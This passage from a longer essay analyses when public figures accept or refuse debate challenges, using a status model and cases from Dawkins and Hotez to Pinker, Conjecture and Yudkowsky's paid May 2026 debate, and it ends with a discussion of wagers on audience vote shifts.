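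As a made-up example, suppose an audience rates one speaker's standing at 80 out of 100 and the other's at 20, and seeing them together moves each rating a tenth of the way towards the other. The gap is 60, so the first speaker drops 6 points to 74 and the second rises 6 points to 26 before either speaks. If the ratings were 80 and 75, each would move by only half a point.

The debate then changes the ratings again. Suppose the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. Counting both changes, the better-known speaker is up 4 points after a win and down 16 after a loss, so they need an 80 percent chance of winning to break even, while the challenger needs only a 20 percent chance.

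If people care about their standing, we should therefore expect them to challenge people of higher status and refuse challenges from people of lower status. Challenges should also be common, because posting one takes a minute and a challenger who is refused can tell everyone that the other person is scared. A challenge is a good signal of confidence only if the other person might accept it, because someone with a hopeless case can safely challenge a person who always refuses.

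The second step is the weakest. A famous scientist might look more impressive next to someone who talks nonsense, and so gain from the pairing. The argument also leaves out what the better-known speaker might lose by refusing. If they would lose more than 6 points that way, they should accept even if they expect only to break even on the debate itself. This gives challengers a reason to make refusal as embarrassing as they can.

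### What a refusal shows about the case

A refusal is evidence of a weak case only if people with weak cases refuse more often than people with strong ones. In the example, the better-known speaker needs an 80 percent chance of winning to accept. Under the earlier model, with equal skill and t at 0.2, that speaker wins 55 percent of the time if right and 45 percent if wrong, and should refuse either way. Even with t at 1, a speaker who is right wins only 73 percent of the time. A speaker who is right should accept only when t is above about 1.4, so a refusal is evidence of being wrong only above that value.

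If debates reward skill much more than truth, then refusing to debate is little evidence about who is right. A challenger who calls a refusal damning has to believe that the debate would have been a good test of who is right.

People also act on what they believe, and most people who argue about AI risk in public believe they are right. A refusal could reveal private doubt, but not an error the person is unaware of.

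The table shows how a refusal or an acceptance should change an onlooker's belief that the person challenged is right, starting from 50 percent. The refusal rates are invented.

| Challenger | Refuses if right | Refuses if wrong | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser-known, equal rates | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Lesser-known, slightly different rates | 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |
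| A peer | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |

If the rates are equal, neither accepting nor refusing is evidence about the case. If they differ slightly, a refusal is still almost no evidence, because nearly everyone refuses, but an acceptance is quite strong evidence. But refusing a peer should, on these numbers, cut an onlooker's confidence by a third.

On the same numbers, averaged over right and wrong, people refuse a peer 45 percent of the time and a lesser-known challenger 90 percent of the time. That likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a gap in status is much stronger evidence than the first two rows give about the case. But onlookers can usually see for themselves which person is more famous, so they learn little about status from a refusal.

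### Biologists and creationists

The best-known statement of the status argument is the put-down "That would look great on your CV, not so good on mine." The biologist Richard Dawkins made it famous, but in a footnote to his 2006 book *The God Delusion*, quoted in *Richard Dawkins won't debate creationists* (2012), he credits it to an unnamed distinguished colleague whose words "should be read in an Australian accent". In a later Guardian article, quoted in *Why Richard Dawkins is (not) qualified to debate William Lane Craig* (2014), he credits it to "the then president of the Royal Society", Britain's national academy of sciences.

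Both clues fit Robert May, a Sydney-born ecologist who was president of the Royal Society from 2000 to 2005. An obituary from NCSE, a group that defends the teaching of evolution, also reports the remark as May's reply to a creationist (*Robert M. May, physicist turned ecologist, dies at 84*). It gives no source, so the attribution is likely but second-hand.

Dawkins has openly used rank to choose opponents. In Christian Today's *Dawkins defends decision not to debate apologist William Lane Craig*, he says he would be happy to debate "a bishop, a cardinal, a pope, an archbishop", and has done so, but does not take on creationists. In Christian Today's *An open letter to Richard Dawkins*, a Scottish Presbyterian points out that he has become moderator of the Free Church and asks, "would that be enough status for you?"

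People can also take a challenge to debate as a compliment. The philosopher Peter Boghossian was "bursting with pride" when he appeared on a list of the ten atheists "most wanted" for a debate, according to *The 10 atheists "most wanted to debate" list, and the defeasibility test* (2013).

Dawkins's other main reason for refusing, reported in Gospel Herald's *Dawkins Refuses to Debate Intelligent Design Scholars*, is that a scientist who shares a platform with a creationist gives creationists unearned respectability. The Christian Post quotes him as saying that creationists would lose the argument, but that the event "makes it look like there really is an argument to be had". This is a stronger reason than protecting a CV, because it applies even to a biologist who doesn't care about personal standing, and winning the debate would not remove the problem.

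The biologists who refused to debate were right about evolution, so anyone who took their refusals as a sign of a weak case would have moved towards a false conclusion.

The dispute over Craig, a Christian philosopher who debates the existence of God, is less clear-cut. Dawkins used the CV remark to turn him down in a January 2007 letter, reproduced in *Dawkins Refuses God-Debate with William Lane Craig*. That article began as a press release for Craig's 2011 speaking tour, so its commentary is partisan, but it also reproduces a letter to Dawkins from Daniel Came, an atheist who taught philosophy at Oxford. Came pointed out that Craig had two doctorates and more than thirty books, and that Dawkins had been willing to talk to American pastors with much weaker academic credentials. He warned that the refusal was "apt to be interpreted as cowardice".

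A defender of the status theory could reply that the pastors were famous and Craig wasn't. Dawkins wrote that none of the philosophy professors he had consulted had heard of Craig. But Came considered Craig the foremost defender of Christian belief, so people disagreed about how large the gap in status was. Dawkins also gave reasons unrelated to status. According to *Why Dawkins disappoints* (Jones, 2011), he said that he was too busy and that Craig was nothing but a professional debater. If Craig was much the better debater, it made sense for Dawkins to decline, whichever of them was right about God.

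Refusing to debate Craig had a downside for Dawkins. Vallely's *God knows why Dawkins won't show* describes the promoters of Craig's Oxford event leaving an empty chair for Dawkins and advertising his absence on the city's coaches. Under the model, a challenger should make refusal more damaging in this way.

### Peter Hotez in 2023

Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Houston, faced much more serious consequences. In June 2023 he criticised Joe Rogan's podcast interview with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines who was then running for president. Rogan challenged Hotez to debate Kennedy on the show and offered $100,000 to charity. The investor Bill Ackman added $150,000 (Fortune, 2023), and other offers followed. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr* quotes Elon Musk as saying that Hotez is "afraid of a public debate".

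Hotez gave his reasons in an interview with the American Medical Association, *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*. He said scientists settle questions by publishing papers and answering critics at conferences, and don't usually debate them. He had also spent several phone calls, at the request of the National Institutes of Health, trying to explain to Kennedy why vaccines don't cause autism. By his account, Kennedy kept changing the charge, first blaming the measles vaccine, then a preservative, then the spacing of doses. Hotez expected to be "always one behind" in a public debate, and thought it would set the field back.

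This complaint is specifically about time. If a false claim takes ten seconds to make and two minutes to refute, an opponent can make 30 claims in five minutes that a speaker needs an hour to answer. The debate with no time limit that Rogan proposed would reduce the problem, but the opponent could still keep adding false claims.

Hotez's refusal did not keep Kennedy off the air. According to Fox News' *Peter Hotez says he doesn't want to debate vaccines with Robert Kennedy*, Kennedy's campaign said that Rogan had already invited him back. This weakens the argument that refusing denies a bad idea a platform, at least when the opponent already has one. A columnist in The Daily Beast thought Hotez should accept and expose Kennedy as a crank, which assumes that the audience would recognize him as one.

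The status theory can fit almost any outcome unless someone specifies the relevant audience beforehand. In this case, Hotez had far more standing than Kennedy among scientists, which could explain why he refused. But Kennedy was running for president, had one of the most famous surnames in America and was popular with Rogan's listeners. To them, Hotez may have been the lesser-known speaker, who should have gained from sharing a stage, so the theory could also have explained an acceptance.

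Hotez's own reasons explain more. He was right that vaccines don't cause autism, so this is another famous refusal that did not come from the side with the weaker argument.

### Refusals and open offers on AI risk

Biologists' reason for refusing to debate creationists applies poorly to AI risk. A biologist can say that a debate would make a settled question look open. The question of extinction from AI already looks open, because Hinton and the head of Anthropic are worried about it and LeCun and Pinker disagree with them.

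Pinker, whom Alexander challenged to a debate, had the higher status, at least in fame and debating experience. On X, Alexander called him "a world-famous veteran of dozens of debates" and said that he himself had never debated in public. Alexander also gave a reason unrelated to status. He thought Pinker had spent long enough dismissing people who worry about AI as paranoid and preposterous, and should defend that view against someone who would push back. Pinker denied ever insulting Alexander.

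Pinker's refusal to debate Alexander was probably not an attempt to avoid treating him as a peer. Pinker called Alexander's brilliance "enviable", answered him twice in writing, and introduced him in the second reply as a "blogger extraordinaire". All of this raised Alexander's standing at least as much as a shared stage would have.

Pinker was not avoiding the subject either. Four days after his long reply appeared, he discussed it on a podcast with the sceptic Michael Shermer. The episode page, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), lists Pinker's Harvard chair, his membership of the National Academy of Sciences and his two Pulitzer nominations. The title suggests that he had an easier time there than he would have had with Alexander.

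Some pessimists openly invite debate. Conjecture offers to debate anyone who emails with some information about themselves, a topic and a platform. Its default format is a live stream on YouTube or Twitch. It suggests questions such as whether extinction is the default outcome of building powerful AI, and whether a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence is feasible. As examples, it links to debates between its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and the software investor Joseph Jacks, and between Hanson and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

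An open offer is a better signal than a challenge to one famous person, because someone might accept it. Conjecture has made an open offer, but it says it can't take every request and will "give priority to people with more reach and/or prominence". The status model predicts this preference, but a company that wants many people to hear about AI risk would do the same even if it didn't care about its own status. Conjecture also promises to explain why it has turned someone down, which is more unusual.

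The commenter who criticized Conjecture's offer on the forum LessWrong doubted that debates lead to the truth. They were "pretty disappointed with this sort of 'debate me' communications policy" and thought a company could communicate about a complicated subject in plenty of other ways, but they did not accuse Conjecture of seeking status. Conjecture had also argued that public debate forces people to be consistent over time or admit that they have changed their minds. The commenter's doubt doesn't answer that argument, although a written record would have the same effect.

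People of similar standing seem to agree to debates more easily. In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, at a research conference. They began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject, and held a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Neither had much standing to lose by appearing with the other. Both were also there to find out where they disagreed, which may matter more than their similar standing.

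These cases can't show how common the pattern is. Challenges between unknown people don't make the news, so the reported ones would mostly be aimed at famous people even if challengers picked their opponents at random. Quiet refusals also leave no public record. A proper test would need a full list of invitations and answers, which an organiser such as Munk Debates could compile.

### Telling the reasons for a refusal apart

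People who refuse to debate rarely admit that they are worried about losing, so their stated reasons need checking against their other behavior. The table is a rough guide for doing this.

| Reason for refusing | What else the person would probably do |
|---|---|
| Protecting their status | Accept famous opponents in the same format |
| Lack of time | Turn down other long commitments |
| Fear of harassment | Prefer private exchanges, or avoid the subject |
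| Distrust of the format | Refuse everyone on stage, but answer critics in writing |
| Fear of a better debater | Answer that person in writing, and debate weaker speakers |
| Doubts about their own case | Avoid well-informed critics in every format |

Lack of time is the most believable excuse for refusing a debate, and often the easiest to test. It doesn't explain Pinker's refusal well, because his two replies must have taken far longer to write than a debate would have taken. It is more plausible for someone who gets a challenge every week, since agreeing to one also means having to explain to the next challenger why they don't get the same treatment.

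Fear of harassment can be a good reason to refuse a debate. Hotez had grounds for that fear, because a hostile television segment by Tucker Carlson had set off a wave of harassment a year earlier. But the threats and public confrontations described in WBUR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) came after he refused, so they can't have caused the refusal. Refusing didn't protect him, and accepting might have been no worse. On a much smaller scale, Alexander apologised to Pinker for "unintentionally harassing" him, after would-be hosts had rushed to arrange a debate that Pinker hadn't agreed to. Hosts can gain an audience from a debate whether or not it benefits the speakers, so they have their own reasons to press people to accept.

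Distrust of the format fits Pinker's refusal best, since by his own account he has rarely taken part in such debates, and his objections apply to any opponent. It fits Hotez's fairly well, because he was willing to return to Rogan's show without Kennedy. Fear of a better debater would explain some of the same behaviour, including Pinker's refusal, though Alexander's lack of experience makes that less likely in his case.

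Only the last row of the table, refusing because of private doubts about one's own arguments, bears directly on who is right. Writing books and giving interviews doesn't rule out such doubts, because neither requires answering an informed opponent. Pinker, however, invited Alexander, an informed critic, to reply and then answered him at length. That doesn't make Pinker's arguments correct, but it is good evidence that he didn't refuse to debate because he privately doubted them.

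### When it pays to accept anyone

In the model, an audience takes a shared stage as a sign of equal standing. That assumption is no longer reasonable if one speaker is known to debate everybody. When a chess grandmaster plays thirty amateurs at once, the audience doesn't see them as equals.

Suppose this makes the ratings of the two speakers, at 80 and 20, move only a hundredth of the way towards each other. The better-known speaker then loses 0.6 points instead of 6. If the audience also gives 2 points of credit for facing critics, that speaker gains 1.4 points by accepting, while someone who usually picks opponents carefully would lose 4. The result of the debate also affects the ratings, but one poor performance should matter less for a speaker audiences have watched many times.

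Shapira is the clearest example in the AI debate. He let attendees at LessOnline challenge him one after another, and nobody had reason to think he regarded each of them as an equal authority. Arguing with people is his job, so he benefits from being known as someone who will debate anyone. A researcher benefits less from that reputation and gives up working time to build it.

An acceptance is also weaker evidence when it comes from a host who accepts everybody, since that host would have accepted whether right or wrong. In the table of refusal rates, an acceptance raised an onlooker's confidence because people with weak cases accepted less often.

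People whose reputations are good but not yet secure probably have the most to lose from a debate. They have enough standing that appearing with a challenger can raise the challenger's status, and an audience that doesn't know them well may infer a lot about them from one appearance.

### Weak arguments from the better-known side

Status may also affect how well people argue once they agree to debate. Hanson describes arguing with people of higher status in a passage quoted in *Very good sentences*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. They are careful to offer good arguments and to give him credit for his when elites consider his position reasonable, but they feel comfortable offering "very weak and incoherent arguments" when it goes against elite opinion. He thinks they argue well when they expect to be rewarded for it, and an audience that already regards the challenger as a crank doesn't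 reward them.

If Hanson is right, a debate can mislead both listeners and the challenger. Listeners may hear a famous person argue badly and conclude that the speaker has no good arguments, when the speaker had no reason to prepare any. The challenger may beat those arguments and wrongly conclude that the unfashionable view has passed a serious test.

A more charitable explanation is that a short answer can be reasonable, because someone who thinks a claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true needs only a little evidence to keep dismissing it. That doesn't justify an incoherent answer, though. Also, Hanson's evidence is his own experience, and his many unfashionable views have given him many chances to notice the pattern and some motive to see it.

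Alexander's complaint against Pinker is similar. He accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker disputes this account of his writing. Whatever he had written before, his replies after the challenge dealt with the arguments in detail. The public challenge may have made a careful answer worth the effort, even though the debate never happened.

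### Published debate policies

One proposed remedy is a debate policy, a written public promise to accept any challenge that meets certain conditions. A policy might require challengers to publish a detailed argument first, agree to a structure and accept a rule for when the debate ends. This is meant to replace potentially biased judgments about who is worth talking to with conditions that a stranger can meet.

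A policy on which debates to accept could fix several of the problems above. If someone accepts because their own rules require it, the audience has less reason to treat the challenger as a peer, so the person accepting loses less status. Rules can also save time, because people who only want attention may not do the work needed to qualify. Suppose a public figure gets 200 challenges a year, of which 20 are worthwhile. If half of the worthwhile challengers meet the conditions and only 5 percent of the others do, 19 debates remain and 10 of them are worth having. The drawback is that the conditions put off the other 10 worthwhile challengers.

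Most importantly, a published policy for accepting debates makes refusals informative. A famous person can have many innocent reasons to turn down a stranger, but few of them apply if the stranger has met that person's published conditions.

How much a refusal tells us depends on the conditions a person sets for debating. Dawkins's preference for bishops and cardinals is a workable policy, and outsiders can easily check whether a challenger qualifies, but it selects for rank, which has little to do with the quality of an argument. Boghossian won't debate anyone who hasn't passed Matt McCormick's "defeasibility test", in which believers must first look into their own hearts. A belief is defeasible if new evidence could overturn it, so the aim is sensible. But nobody can check what a challenger finds there, and a condition that only the refuser can judge can be used to excuse any refusal.

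A promise also needs a penalty for breaking it, and there is none if few people know about the policy. Keeping the promise may also take too much time if the person who made it is very busy. Nineteen debates a year is a lot for a working scientist. They could instead promise a short written answer, and keep live debates for challengers who find a mistake in it. Even Conjecture's more modest promise to explain its rejections would help, because onlookers could compare the explanations and see whether obscure critics with good arguments got the same answer as everyone else.

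## The $10,000 debate of May 2026

Yudkowsky's paid debate with an anonymous challenger is a good test of the status argument because the gap in status between the speakers was so wide. Yudkowsky had co-written a bestseller about extinction from AI, and his opponent used an X account whose name was a string of letters and numbers. If sharing a stage lowers the better-known speaker's standing, this debate should have lowered Yudkowsky's somewhat, and a forum post soon argued that it had.

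### The terms

The challenger had earlier offered to pay someone $5,000 to debate him. Shapira volunteered, and he said the challenger was considering him until Yudkowsky agreed to do it for $10,000. An escrow company held the money, and Yudkowsky only had to show up to collect it. Both men accepted Shapira as host. He scheduled the recording for Monday 4 May and was inclined not to broadcast it live, partly because the challenger, who wanted his camera off, might accidentally reveal who he was.

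The challenger predicted that Shapira would refuse to post the video. The video was out by 8 May, when Shapira held a livestream about the reaction to it. One segment was titled "YouTube Reacts: 'Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged'".

The distinction between Shapira's personal channel and Doom Debates didn't last. *Please Be Serious*, the LessWrong post that criticised Yudkowsky for taking part, calls the debate a Doom Debates podcast. Shapira himself spoke of getting Yudkowsky "back on the show" in his 22 May livestream, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. People who forget which channel a debate was on may also forget why a speaker agreed to it.

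### What happened in the debate

According to *Please Be Serious*, the challenger, an "AI lab director", quickly made a mess of the debate by interrupting, yelling and swearing. He was anonymous, so viewers couldn't check the job title.

He reportedly opened by announcing that he forfeited, then repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky to disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did. The subject was already in the news. In April someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Shapira had hosted a debate with an engineer who thought Yudkowsky's writing had helped create the climate for such attacks.

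The debate apparently included one exchange about extinction itself. The challenger argued that nobody can predict the future, so Yudkowsky had no right to be confident. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing which lottery number will win is a good reason to expect any given ticket to lose. This answers the general objection, because someone can be uncertain about the details and still be confident about the result. But it doesn't show that human survival is as unlikely as a winning ticket, which the two men would have needed to debate.

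One listener thought neither speaker had come to find the truth. By this listener's account, the challenger said he had arranged the debate to pay Yudkowsky, and believed the payment would let him restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI, on grounds of "trade libel and commercial disparagement". Shapira's follow-up stream had a segment on this "Anti-Disparagement Legal Theory". It is hard to see how the theory could work if the money was only for showing up, as Shapira described the terms.

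The same listener thought Yudkowsky had treated the event no more seriously than the challenger did, but that the challenger gave up on a real debate first. The challenger had prepared nicknames and puns but few facts. Another listener defended Yudkowsky, saying he had correctly judged what sort of conversation it would be and had behaved far more seriously than his opponent. A third said the event was a public demand by the challenger, not a debate.

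Alexander later admitted that he hadn't challenged Pinker to seek truth either, but his challenge led to long written arguments about AI, while this one led mostly to arguments about Yudkowsky. If the challenger really did forfeit at the start, then who came off better is no evidence about extinction, and t in the earlier model would be close to zero.

### The case against accepting

*Please Be Serious* argues that respected people are careful about whom they appear with, partly because their time is limited but mainly because a reputation becomes worth protecting as it grows. Someone who often takes part in farces loses people's respect. The post says Yudkowsky has fewer other claims to respect than most public figures, because he didn't finish high school and isn't a very charismatic speaker. It adds that many people associate him with AI safety, so the whole movement loses respect when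 he does. The post ends by asking him to keep writing and stop making public appearances. In the comments, its author suggests Soares as a better speaker.

This differs slightly from the status model, in which an audience thinks less of a speaker for appearing with someone obscure. On the post's account, a shouting match with a Nobel laureate could do as much harm as one with a stranger. If farce is the problem, Yudkowsky should avoid famous people who shout, but he could safely debate unknown people under a strict moderator. Under the status model, he should turn down unknown challengers, however polite.

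The post also concedes that Yudkowsky "may have come across as sane in comparison". If so, appearing next to someone who was yelling may have helped him, contrary to the status argument.

The challenger's anonymity also affected what he could gain or lose. The put-down that a debate would look great on his CV doesn't work, because he couldn't list it there without revealing who he was. His account could gain followers, but he could gain little standing under his own name. He also had little to lose, because if he behaved badly, viewers could hold only Yudkowsky responsible, for agreeing to appear, and Shapira, for hosting. A commenter who otherwise defended Yudkowsky agreed that it is probably wise to avoid opponents who stay anonymous during the event.

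Much of the post is about Yudkowsky's clothes. He wore a steampunk outfit, which mixes Victorian dress with imaginary machinery, and the post's author thought it would put off a general audience. That may be true, but it isn't a drawback of accepting this debate, because he could have worn a suit to it or the same outfit to a debate with Bengio.

The post's explanation of his motives is weaker. It quotes him saying he might change his ways if that ever looked like "the difference between death and life", though he would more likely withdraw from public view. The post infers that he thinks humanity is probably doomed, so his reputation hardly matters. His words fit a simpler explanation, that he doubts his image makes that much difference.

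### The replies

Some commenters thought the event was too small to matter. One found that the video had only 17,000 views. That is low for YouTube, but more than 90 times the attendance at Soares's Harvard talk. The post's author replied that the view count so far didn't matter, because anyone who wants to portray Yudkowsky as an "unqualified grifter" can now link to the video. A short clip could reach far more people than the debate did. But Yudkowsky has made many public appearances, and someone looking for an embarrassing clip would probably have found one already.

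Another commenter, who said they had "no love for Yudkowsky", compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric programmer who led the free software movement. Stallman and more conventional advocates made public appearances during the same years, and each reached people the others would have missed. The commenter said the unusual people Yudkowsky attracts have been especially good at spreading his ideas. The post's author replied that it makes more sense to appeal to the general public than to "steam punk enthusiasts". The reply was funny but didn't address the commenter's point, which was about unconventional people in general.

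The comparison with Stallman works only if a movement also has conventional spokespeople and the unconventional ones don't damage them. AI safety has conventional spokespeople in Bengio and Hinton. The underlying disagreement is whether Yudkowsky makes them less credible, and neither side offered evidence about it.

A third reply was that an unpolished manner might help, because people are fed up with trained professionals who can sell them anything. The commenter called this an unproven hunch. The post's author, who is from Florida, suspected the idea came from living in the San Francisco Bay Area and thought people back home would find the outfit distracting. Both could be right about the people they know, since casual clothes may look sincere but a costume may look like another kind of performance.

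Others rejected the description of Yudkowsky as an unimpressive speaker with no credentials. One commenter said he had founded a well-known AI nonprofit and written a well-known book, both rarer than a college degree, and offered to bet on a poll about his speaking ability. The book's reception supports the point about credentials. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a post of the same title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio among the people who praised the book, and say a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress in January. The book's own authors are describing its success here (So8res is Soares's username), but their examples are specific.

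The same defender thought the paid debate was probably unimportant, calling it an event where "this other guy pays to rant". This defends Yudkowsky's speaking in general but leaves open whether he should have accepted this invitation. Another defender, who saw no harm in the outfit, conceded that accepting may have been a mistake.

### One poll, two readings

The only numbers anyone offered about Yudkowsky's public image came from a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris. It asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 respondents said no. *Please Be Serious* presents this as a sign that he is bad at persuading people. The commenter who had offered to bet thought about 45 percent taking him seriously was a good result for someone with such a surprising and alarming message.

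The post's author objected that the poll didn't ask whether people agreed with Yudkowsky. People can take a speaker seriously without agreeing, as the author does with William Lane Craig, the philosopher Dawkins refused to debate. That's a fair distinction, but the two answers are probably related, because people who find a conclusion absurd often think less of the person who holds it.

Testing either reading would require knowing how the same people would respond to Soares. If they were much more willing to take him seriously, the problem would be Yudkowsky, and if they dismissed him at the same rate, it would be the message. Even if the 571 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so the 52.5 percent who answered no wouldn't establish that a majority of the wider population felt that way. The poll also can't show what effect the May debate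 had, because the post cites it as evidence of earlier scepticism.

### What the fee did

Shapira said Yudkowsky wanted the fee to give challengers a way to show that they really wanted a debate. He said Yudkowsky's time was worth far more than $10,000 an hour, so the fee wasn't a "cash grab".

A $10,000 fee shows that a challenger wants the debate to happen, but not that the challenger has a good argument, because it costs the same either way. It mainly screens out people with less money. In the earlier example of 200 challenges a year, 20 of them worthwhile, suppose 2 percent of challengers would pay, whether or not their challenge was worthwhile. That leaves four debates, each with the same one-in-ten chance of being worthwhile as before. Requiring a detailed argument first left 19 debates, 10 of them worthwhile.

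A fee could even make the selection of challengers worse. Someone who wants to understand why Yudkowsky expects extinction can read his books for very little, and so has less reason to pay than someone who wants to confront him in front of an audience and needs him to turn up. If the challenger really thought paying would give him legal control over what Yudkowsky said, he had a reason to pay that had nothing to do with debating.

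The fee might instead compensate for lost standing. In the earlier example, a fee worth 6 points to the better-known speaker would lower the break-even chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent. But nobody knows what standing is worth in dollars. Reacting to the announcement, Paul Crowley said he would want ten times as much to debate this challenger. Shapira, who posts about two debates a week, had volunteered when the offer was $5,000.

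Compensation also has to reach the people who were harmed. If *Please Be Serious* is right, this debate made people respect other AI safety advocates less, but the payment went to Yudkowsky. According to the post, he might use the money well enough to make up for the damage. Donating it publicly would have made that easier to judge.

Being paid can also make agreeing to debate look worse. *Please Be Serious* characterizes Yudkowsky's attitude as "might as well grab that cash while he still can". Shapira evidently expected this charge, since he denied it before the debate. Refusing money doesn't protect a speaker from criticism either, as Hotez found.

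A fee could protect the better-known speaker in one way: an audience that knows he was paid has less reason to assume he regards his opponent as a peer. But it also has less reason to take his acceptance as evidence that he is confident in his case. In the earlier table, the speaker accepts a lesser-known challenger 10 percent of the time if he is right and 5 percent if he is wrong, so accepting could raise an onlooker's belief that he is right from 50 to 67 percent. If money adds 40 percentage points to both rates, making them 50 and 45 percent, accepting raises that belief only to 53 percent.

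Three weeks after the debate, Shapira offered, perhaps jokingly, to dedicate a whole episode to anyone who paid $10,000, under the "same rules as Eliezer". He said that he and his producer had discussed crowdfunding another $10,000 to bring Yudkowsky back, because it was "good content for us". The producer pointed out that they would still need "a sacrificial lamb to debate him". If fans paid, the fee would be evidence that people wanted to watch, but no longer evidence of the opponent's commitment.

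### Whether Yudkowsky lost standing

Nobody surveyed viewers before and after the debate, so there is no direct evidence that it changed what they thought of Yudkowsky or of AI risk. Ordinary opinion polls couldn't have detected a change. Suppose all 17,000 views came from different American adults, and each lowered their rating of Yudkowsky by 6 points out of 100. The average across about 270 million adults would fall by less than a thousandth of a point.

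Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have regretted the debate, since Shapira's follow-up stream had a segment called "Yud Wants Round 2". His standing among researchers was still good enough for Irving to debate him at a conference three months later. According to gustaf's transcript, the audience cheered when Yudkowsky introduced himself as a "well-known Harry Potter fan fiction author". But the audience members were specialists, many of whom presumably already had an opinion of him, and the concern in *Please Be Serious* was about the general public.

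An experiment could separate effects that the post doesn't distinguish. Researchers could recruit people who had never heard of Yudkowsky and show each of them one recording: the paid debate, the debate with Irving, or Yudkowsky speaking alone. He would wear a costume in some versions and ordinary clothes in others. The researchers could then ask each group how seriously they took him and how likely they thought extinction was. The second question matters because viewers might think less of Yudkowsky but become more worried about AI.

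## Betting on how far the audience will move

An audience-shift wager pays according to the audience's votes, unlike the $10,000 Yudkowsky earned for showing up, regardless of the audience's reaction. Two bettors, who can be the speakers or their backers, agree beforehand on a threshold, such as "the side in favour will gain at least 3 points between the first vote and the second", and the result decides who takes the money.

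Nobody seems to have settled a bet like this about AI risk. The closest case is Alexander's challenge to Pinker, which Pinker understood to involve money on audience persuasion and declined. The votes from earlier debates still show a good deal about how such a bet would work.

Its main attraction is speed, because the winner can collect that night.

### What the terms have to cover

A debate can survive a vague voting rule, but once there is a bet, somebody has a reason to dispute it. The terms would have to settle at least these points:

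- Who votes. The people in a hall are easy to count. An online audience is larger, but one person may vote several times, and partisans can recruit their friends.
- When they vote again. A second vote a month later would reward persuasion that lasts, but fewer people would answer.
- How to measure the shift. Suppose an audience goes from 40 percent for, 20 against and 40 undecided to 50 for, 35 against and 15 undecided. The side in favour has gained 10 points of the whole vote, but its share of *decided* votes has fallen from 67 to 59 percent. Its backer wins on one measure and loses on the other.
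- What to do about people who vote once. Hanson's backer would have collected at Jane Street even if the missing voters explained the whole result. Counting only people who vote twice, as the Soho Forum does, prevents this.
- What happens if the vote fails. When the Munk system broke down, a bettor who expected to lose could have refused to accept the email vote. The terms could return both stakes if, say, fewer than 80 percent of the first voters vote again.

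The wording of the resolution can matter as much as any of these. At Soares's Harvard talk, a bet on a gain of at least 5 points would have won on the question of whether the risk was 40 percent or more, but lost on whether the risk should be a global priority.

### A fair handicap

If 10 percent of each camp switches sides, a majority that starts at 67 percent loses about 3.4 points under the swing formula. An even bet on which side gains share therefore favours the minority. A fair bet would give the majority a 3.4-point handicap, so that its backer wins if its share falls by less than 3.4 points.

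At the Munk debate, the share of the audience siding with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67 to 64 percent. An even bet would have paid those who backed LeCun and Mitchell. With the 3.4-point handicap, it would have paid those who backed Bengio and Tegmark, by 0.4 of a point. But the published shares are rounded and the true fall could have been more than 3.4 points, so the bettors would have needed the raw count to settle the handicap bet.

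Bettors could also change the odds instead of using a handicap. If luck and the speakers' form on the night shift the result randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the person backing the minority side wins without a handicap about 75 percent of the time. That person should then put up $300 against the other's $100.

The right handicap depends on how many people switch, which nobody knows in advance. The table gives it in percentage points for several cases.

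| First vote | 5% of each camp switches | 10% switches | 20% switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 67–33 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 80–20 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 90–10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

A wrong guess about how many people will switch sides can decide the bet if the first vote is lopsided, but it hardly matters if the vote is close. If 41 percent of each camp switched, as the Caplan–Hanson totals would imply for evenly matched speakers, a 67 percent majority would need a handicap of about 14 points.

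Bettors could avoid guessing by linking each person's two votes and betting on which side converts the larger fraction of its opponents. Evenly matched teams would then tie however the audience first voted. But at Intelligence Squared, sides that began with at least half the vote nearly always won on a similar measure, so bettors who knew this would back the side that started ahead. If a series had enough past results, a handicap based on them would be better than one based only on the fraction converted.

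### Who should take the bet

A speaker who wants to make money should accept an even-odds bet if they have a better than even chance of moving the audience further than the bet requires. Being right about AI risk improves that chance only as far as it helps them persuade.

The earlier model shows how little that may be. Suppose the stake is $10,000, the handicap has removed any advantage from the starting vote, and t is 0.2. If the speakers are equally skilled, the one who is right would gain about $1,000 on average, and the other would lose about the same amount. A speaker with a skill advantage of 1 would gain about $5,400 on average if right and $3,800 if wrong. The better debater should take the bet either way, so accepting it shows little beyond their expectation that they will persuade people.

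An offer from the weaker debater is more interesting, because a speaker with a skill disadvantage of 1 should offer an even bet only if they are fairly sure they are right and think t is above 1. Alexander said he challenged the far more experienced Pinker because he wanted to see Pinker squirm, which explains the challenge better than great confidence in his own case would.

Money may also make the debate worse. A debater who admits that an opponent has a good point can lose votes, and two people with $10,000 at stake have less reason to help each other find a crux of their disagreement.

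### Packed halls and false first votes

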